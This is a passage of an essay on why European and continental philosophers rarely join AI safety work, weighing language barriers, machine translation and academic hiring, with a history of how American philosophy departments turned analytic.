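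Most of the field's other writing, including the forum posts, exists only in English. An anonymous graduate student, commenting on Daily Nous' *Dominance Of The English Language In Contemporary Philosophy*, said that most important contemporary work is untranslated, which leaves teachers working in French with two options. They can assign texts in English, which is politically and practically difficult, or teach historical works and leave students to catch up alone. A student taught only the historical works might read Kant and Sartre but never encounter population ethics. It would then look as though her philosophical tradition, rather than language, had kept her from AI safety.

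### Reading, speaking and being ignored

For *Epistemic Challenges Faced by Non-native English Speakers in Philosophy* (2025), Peters, Cimendereli and colleagues surveyed 1,615 philosophers in 68 countries in the autumn of 2024, about four fifths of them non-native speakers. After adjusting for factors such as academic position and country, they estimated that non-native speakers took about two hours to read a short article in English and native speakers about one and a half. Non-native speakers had also published 35% fewer articles in English. This gap was larger for philosophers whose first language is further from English, at an estimated 14% for Dutch speakers and 47% for Chinese speakers.

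An extra half hour per article wouldn't keep a curious philosopher from reading about AI risk, but speaking English seems to be a greater difficulty. Among non-native speakers, 65% had at some point avoided asking a question at an event in English because they lacked confidence, compared with 16% of native speakers, and 35% had stayed away from an event, compared with 5%. People enter AI safety largely through conversations, fellowships and shared offices, so a philosopher who stays silent at a workshop is less likely to meet anyone who could bring her into the field.

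The answers are self-reports from volunteers, and philosophers who had struggled with English may have been more likely to take part, but the gaps are too wide for that to explain all of them. The survey also found that 88% of the non-native speakers thought using English so much had at some time weakened their ability to discuss philosophy in their first language. A French philosopher who joined the field might therefore find it harder to explain AI safety to colleagues at home.

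Language could explain why safety researchers don't cite recent French, German and Italian books, and could partly explain why some European philosophers don't take part in the field's discussions. It doesn't explain why Jonas goes unread in English or why most Dutch philosophers don't write about extinction. It also can't explain why LessWrong ignored academic philosophers, since most of those it ignored wrote in English.

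### Machine translation as a natural test

Since 2023, anyone with access to a language model has been able to get a passable English translation of a French or German book within minutes. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) describes language models as a cheap way to read foreign literature and to write in English. If language was the barrier, safety researchers should now cite more work from other languages, especially since they are among the heaviest users of these models.

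A researcher could count references in AI safety papers to books that exist only in French, German or Italian, before and after 2023. The share before 2023 is probably close to zero. If it were one in 2,166, the share Schwitzgebel and colleagues found for recent works, and then rose to half a percent, a sample of 2,166 references would contain about eleven instead of one, which would be enough to notice.

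Citations of untranslated European books could have risen after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 simply because the release set off a worldwide surge of interest in AI risk. The count would need a comparison group of European books on similar subjects that already had English editions, and only a faster rise among the untranslated books would point to language. Access to translation also changed less suddenly than the release date suggests. *Science Across Languages* (2025) notes that systems such as Google Translate and DeepL were already the standard tools for general and professional translation before language models.

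Translation may also work better for some kinds of philosophy than for others. Contesi and Terrone note that a chemist loses nothing by reading a French law of gases in English, while a literary scholar needs Proust's original French, and that philosophers disagree about whether their subject is more like chemistry or literary study. When language models translate, they can also choose terms that are unusual in scholarly writing, which matters more for a book on Heidegger than for one on decision theory. If language was the main barrier, machine translation should first increase references to untranslated analytic books. It should not change references to Jonas, whom safety researchers could already read in English.

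Machine translation helps only readers who already know which books to translate. A safety researcher who has never heard of a philosopher in Turin won't paste her book into a chatbot, and most recommendations in the field come from people who read English. If citations stay flat, language may never have been the barrier, or nobody may have told safety researchers what to look for. Someone could test which explanation is right by sending translated summaries of a few dozen untranslated books to a random half of a group of safety researchers and checking, a year or two later, whether that half had cited the books more often than the other half.

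## Academic careers and hiring

According to the hiring explanation, philosophers write about what will get them hired, and European departments long gave no credit for work on AI risk. A young philosopher in Turin or Freiburg who took up the subject would have spent her most important publishing years on papers that no appointment committee wanted. This barrier would affect analytic and continental philosophers alike until they had permanent posts, even if they read English easily and had friends in Berkeley.

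Nobody seems to have checked how European hiring committees treated applicants who wrote about AI risk, so the case for this explanation rests on how hiring works there and on a historical parallel.

### Who decides

The table compares the usual routes to a permanent post in philosophy in five countries.

| Country | Who decides | What counts | Junior posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | A committee of professors, staff and students ranks about three candidates; the university head or a state minister makes the offer | A second thesis or equivalent work, publications, grants, outside reviews | Temporary, normally up to six years before the doctorate and six after |
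| France | A national council screens candidates, then a university committee with many outside members ranks them | Doctorate, publications and, in practice, a state teaching exam | Temporary contracts of a few years, then a permanent lectureship after a one-year trial |
| Netherlands | A committee in the faculty, with the dean's approval | Publications, mostly in English, grants and teaching | Postdoctoral posts of one to four years; assistant professors now become permanent fairly quickly |
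| Britain | A university panel, led by the department | Publications that will do well in the national research assessment, teaching, grants | Fixed-term posts of up to about three years, then a lectureship with probation |
| United States | The department votes and the dean approves | Letters, a writing sample, publications, the reputation of the doctoral department | Temporary posts of one to three years, then about six years before a tenure decision |

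Academics in Germany depend on other people's approval for the longest time. Few posts below the professorship are permanent, and universities rarely promote their own junior staff to a chair, so candidates have to appeal to committees elsewhere. Each chair also has an official field, such as practical philosophy or the history of German idealism. A committee filling a chair in either field has little reason to choose an expert on superintelligence.

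French philosophers can have a permanent post by their mid-thirties, often after taking the *agrégation*, a competitive state exam for teachers in which candidates write long essays and comment on set authors from the history of philosophy. Candidates spend months on Plato or Kant and are unlikely to come across population ethics. French lecturers get permanent posts earlier than Germans, but there is little sign that they take up AI risk earlier in their careers, which is evidence against the idea that fear of hiring committees keeps philosophers away from the subject. The French books that argue over uncontrollable AI, by Ganascia and by Hoang and El Mhamdi, were written by scientists.

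British and American hiring committees did not reward work on AI risk either, at least until leading journals began to publish it. Nick Beckstead, who wrote his thesis on the far future, went to work at Bostrom's institute and then for a donor, not in an ordinary department. English-speaking philosophers therefore faced hiring pressure too, and differed from European philosophers mainly in having other jobs available. This weakens hiring as an alternative explanation to networks and funding, which explain why those other jobs were in Oxford and the Bay Area.

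### How American departments turned analytic

The best-documented case in which hiring established a philosophical tradition comes from the United States. *The Analytic Turn in American Philosophy* (Verhaegh, 2025) uses letters, budgets, tenure files and annual reports from Princeton, Yale and Columbia to reconstruct how American philosophy became analytic between about 1940 and 1970.

According to the first part of Verhaegh's study, senior professors at all three universities used hiring in the 1930s and 1940s to keep analytic philosophy out. They thought philosophy belonged with the humanities and saw the Vienna Circle's followers as a threat to it. Many of their students disagreed, but had careers to think about. Morton White was interested in the philosophy of science but wrote his dissertation on the origins of John Dewey's philosophy. He later wrote of an "instinct for survival" that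 led people who might have written daring theses to choose safer, historical ones. The hiring explanation attributes the same behaviour to European philosophers, though in White's case the unrewarded subject was analytic.

The chairmen who took over in the 1950s wanted "balance", which meant different things in different departments. At Princeton, Ledger Wood used it to bring in analytic philosophers. When two senior professors neared retirement, he and the university president agreed that one successor should be humanistic and the other logical and scientific. In 1955 they hired Gregory Vlastos, a specialist in ancient philosophy, and Carl Hempel, a logical empiricist. At Yale, Brand Blanshard, an opponent of the Vienna Circle, used the same word to limit analytic hiring.

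Columbia's philosophers didn't want a balance between schools of philosophy. In 1953, ten of the department's eleven tenured professors came from its own school, which followed Dewey, and seven of the next eight assistant professors had Columbia doctorates. The administration worried about the department's reputation. In 1960 the provost replaced the chairman and offered money for two new full professors if the department got outside endorsement for its choices and kept a balance between "analysts" and "humanists".

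Hardly anyone thought that a balanced department needed phenomenologists, existentialists or Marxists. Blanshard wrote that existentialists could not teach students to write and think clearly. Verhaegh points out that during the Cold War, the goal of a balanced department also gave chairmen a respectable reason not to hire anyone politically controversial.

Vlastos, Princeton's humanistic appointment, ended the policy after he became chairman in 1960. He wanted "true excellence", which he and Hempel took to mean analytic philosophy. In the first half of the 1960s Princeton hired about a dozen people, all analytic philosophers or specialists in the history and philosophy of science.

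The postwar American job market favored analytic philosophers. Student numbers rose from 2.6 million in 1949 to 8 million in 1969, and eleven leading philosophy departments grew from an average of about six professors to seventeen. Even chairmen who only wanted a balanced department needed logicians, who were scarce partly because departments had refused to hire the people who would have trained them. Carl Hempel's salary almost doubled between 1956 and 1966, while prices rose by 19%. W. V. Quine's at Harvard more than tripled between 1952 and 1965, as other universities kept trying to hire him. Administrators took these offers as a measure of quality, so analytic philosophers got better posts and lighter teaching, which made them still more attractive.

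Columbia could not afford to compete, and Yale, under Blanshard's successor, did not want to. Within two years Yale lost four philosophers, most of them analytic, to Pittsburgh. Yale's two camps then blocked each other's candidates for most of the 1970s. In national reputation surveys, Princeton rose from sixth in 1957 to first in 1969, while Yale fell from second to thirteenth by 1982.

The word "continental" hardly appears in the three departments' records before about 1965. It became common when students who were reading Arendt, Beauvoir and Marcuse complained that their courses were dry and technical. Princeton hired two younger philosophers to teach phenomenology and existentialism. Walter Kaufmann, a Nietzsche scholar whose promotion Vlastos had held up, now had offers from elsewhere, and his salary rose from $22,500 to $29,000 in two years. So demand could raise a continental philosopher's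 salary too. Still, Princeton's chairman described such hiring as a compromise between excellence and what undergraduates expected.

Verhaegh warns against looking for a single cause and lists ten, among them the Great Depression, the growth of universities, and the habit of confusing a philosopher's market value with the quality of the work. The list includes Cold War politics, but Verhaegh does not consider it decisive, because anticommunists targeted neither analytic philosophers nor their humanistic rivals. Hanna gives politics more weight. Verhaegh's study covers three rich universities, but Strassfeld (2018) reached a compatible conclusion in *American Divide*. He uses data on hiring and promotion to argue that the institutions of American higher education played a decisive role in creating the analytic–continental divide.

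Neither study explains what happened in Europe, but Verhaegh names three conditions that made the American cycle possible. No collective agreement capped salaries, universities competed fiercely, and departments recruited through private offers instead of public advertisements. Much of continental Europe lacks at least one of these conditions. France pays its lecturers on a national scale, and a collective agreement sets Dutch salaries. German professors can bargain when another university wants them, but junior staff mostly can't. If the same conditions matter today, a new subject such as AI risk should spread more slowly through European departments than through American ones, whatever tradition its authors belong to.

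### The market for philosophers of AI

Demand for philosophers who work on AI has risen quickly. In *AI in the philosophy job market*, Lassiter (2026) searched the advertisements on PhilJobs, the main site for academic philosophy jobs in English, for AI and related terms. The share that mentioned them rose from roughly 1% in 2013 to 16% in 2025. Most of these advertisements were for junior posts, and the largest numbers were for jobs in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong.

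Lassiter used a language model for the search and estimates an error of 10 to 15% in any year. *AI and the Job Market for Philosophers*, a blog post replying to the study, points out that the share rose between 2023 and 2025 because there were fewer philosophy jobs overall, not because there were more in AI. The 2026 figures are only partial. A graduate student commenting on Lassiter's post put the share so far at well over a quarter of advertisements, counting technology as well as AI.

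For job seekers, though, the share matters more than the total. Another commenter advised applicants to "throw a bone" to AI in some of their publications so they could claim it as a specialism, then return to their own interests once hired. Morton White did much the same with Dewey. A third commenter expected the effect to last even if the demand doesn't, because the people hired now will publish on AI and train students in it.

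Job advertisements that mention AI usually aren't for work on extinction. They may be for teaching the ethics of algorithms or the philosophy of mind. The Netherlands is among the leaders in Lassiter's figures, yet most Dutch philosophers of technology leave extinction out of their work. Departments and their funders have plainly not been avoiding AI, so if hiring explains this omission, it is because of which questions about AI they have in mind.

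Only about 14% of the job advertisements that mentioned AI also mentioned the philosophy of technology or the social study of science, where phenomenologists and critical theorists have done much of their work on machines. Lassiter concludes that hiring so far doesn't seem to engage with historical and non-analytic traditions. He could not count posts advertised only in languages other than English, so his data provide little information about hiring in Germany, France or Italy.

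One German advertisement differs sharply from this pattern. The University of Osnabrück's *Job Opening* offers either one postdoctoral post or two half-time doctoral posts in a group on the ethics and critical theories of AI, starting in October 2026. It lists continental philosophy and critical social philosophy as possible areas of focus. The posts last 36 months, so whoever is hired will soon have to apply for another job. A continental philosopher could be paid to write about AI in this group, but the advertised work is critical reflection on AI's effects on society, with no mention of loss of control.

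### Philosophers at AI companies

Philosophers can bypass academic committees by working for companies and non-profits, but there are few such jobs. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in June 2026 that the company had "just hired a whole bunch" of philosophers, according to the University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026). *La inteligencia artificial promete trabajo a filósofos*, from the Argentine news site Letra P, reports half a dozen or more philosophers each at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but no vacancies specifically for philosophers at either company or at OpenAI.

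Humphreys (2026), in the Irish Times article *Why you should quit the coding job and retrain as a philosopher*, reports that OpenAI has not replaced its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, since she left. Leiter Reports dismissed the philosopher Luciano Floridi's claim that departments are "haemorrhaging" staff to AI companies, since there are still far more philosophy PhDs than jobs for them. Universities remain the main employer of philosophers, so academic committees still influence what most of them write.

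The philosophers who have moved into AI work mostly trained at English-speaking universities. Amanda Askell, who leads the work on the character of Anthropic's chatbot, studied at Dundee and Oxford, then took a doctorate at New York University (W Magazine's *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* mentions Oxford and New York). Iason Gabriel of DeepMind and Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic have doctorates from Oxford. Readers of Daily Nous added Geoff Keeling of Google, who trained at Bristol; Patrick Butlin of the non-profit Eleos AI, who trained at King's College London; and Lisa Miracchi Titus, who has a doctorate from Rutgers and left a tenured post in Pennsylvania for Meta.

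David Chalmers, who teaches at New York University (NYU), commented that about eight of the people mentioned had connections to the university. He may know more people from there than from elsewhere. But NYU, Rutgers and Oxford also have the sort of strongly analytic departments that the American cycle of hiring and prestige favoured, so hiring decisions from half a century ago may still influence whom AI companies find.

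Johnny Søraker, who works at Google, and Pak-Hang Wong, who worked in industry before returning to a university, both took their doctorates at Twente in the Netherlands. So Dutch training doesn't keep a philosopher out of technology companies. Neither man is known for work on existential risk, which fits what their teachers worked on.

### Professors with nothing to lose

If committees deterred philosophers from writing about AI risk, those who no longer need a committee's approval should be freer to take it up. Metzinger partly fits. He already had a chair when he wrote his essay on the anti-natalist machine, and had retired from it when he called for the moratorium. But he had already warned in *The Ego Tunnel* (2009) against creating machines that suffer, so he had not been hiding his interest until he retired. Dupuy also had a secure position and kept writing about catastrophes into old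 age, but AI was not one of them.

Hiring does not easily explain why Jürgen Habermas never made human extinction by AI one of his themes. He retired from Frankfurt in 1994 and was free to write about anything, and in 2001 he published a book on human nature and genetic engineering, a subject that transhumanists had also taken up. Julian Nida-Rümelin had a secure chair in Munich when he co-wrote *Digitaler Humanismus*, and the book's view of computers is a reason not to worry about superintelligence.

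Hundreds of other professors in Europe have had the same freedom, and few seem to have used it to work on AI risk. This counts against the idea that philosophers wanted to work on the subject but were afraid of hiring committees. It counts less against the idea that committees selected people with other interests. If committees prefer Kant scholars for thirty years, most of the professors who reach retirement will be Kant scholars, and those who have never read decision theory are unlikely to start then. The choices of established professors therefore can't show whether different appointments would have produced a different literature.

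Young Europeans who left universities for AI safety would make a better test, though nobody seems to have compiled a list of them. The examples that come to mind don't quite fit. Marius Hobbhahn came to Apollo Research from machine learning at Tübingen, so his career never depended on philosophy committees. William D'Alessandro went from Munich to a donor-funded fellowship and then back to an academic one. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left a doctorate in philosophy and later worked at OpenAI, is American.

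A researcher could collect such cases and compare what each person published before and after leaving. For example, a philosopher from Bologna might write only about Kripke while applying for lectureships, then about AI risk within a year of joining a London institute. If she had been posting about AI risk under a pseudonym all along, the job market kept her from publishing on it, but if she discovered the subject through the institute, her earlier unfamiliarity with it is the better explanation.

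### Whether hiring is a rival or a means

A hiring committee can turn down a philosopher who works on AI risk because of her tradition or because of her subject. Only the first reason would directly support the analytic–continental split as an explanation for the lack of contact.

The analytic–continental divide works through hiring if a Berkeley department rejects a phenomenologist because its members think phenomenology lacks rigour. Princeton is the clearest example, since Vlastos and Hempel treated excellence and analytic philosophy as nearly the same thing. A European department where most professors work on Husserl could exclude an analytic applicant in the same way, which would probably leave fewer local philosophers who might read Bostrom.

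Hiring is a rival explanation to the analytic–continental split, because a Dutch department might reject an analytic philosopher simply because it wants someone who works on the ethics of medical software. The analytic philosophers in Europe who leave extinction out of their work are evidence for this explanation. Beckstead's move out of ordinary academic jobs is also evidence, because his subject had no obvious place in American departments even though his tradition dominated them.

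In the United States, hiring also helped to create the divide, as Hanna's account suggested. In 1950 the quarrel at Princeton, Yale and Columbia was between scientific and humanistic philosophers, and most of the humanists followed Dewey, idealism or religious traditions, not Heidegger. An explanation that treats the analytic and continental traditions as already formed therefore leaves out part of the cause. But the appointments wouldn't have mattered for AI safety if the people appointed had taught the same books in the same way, so the content of the traditions is still part of the explanation.

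To separate the effect of subject from that of tradition, a researcher would have to compare applicants for the same posts. The comparison would test whether philosophers who have written about AI risk get fewer interviews than those with similar records who haven't, and whether any penalty is the same for analytic and continental applicants. An equal penalty would support the hiring explanation, while a penalty on one tradition, whatever the applicant's subject, would support the divide explanation. Verhaegh could read the confidential letters about Princeton's candidates because they are now in an archive. For current appointments, a researcher would have to use published CVs and the wording of advertisements, or persuade universities to send committees invented applications that differ only in subject and tradition.
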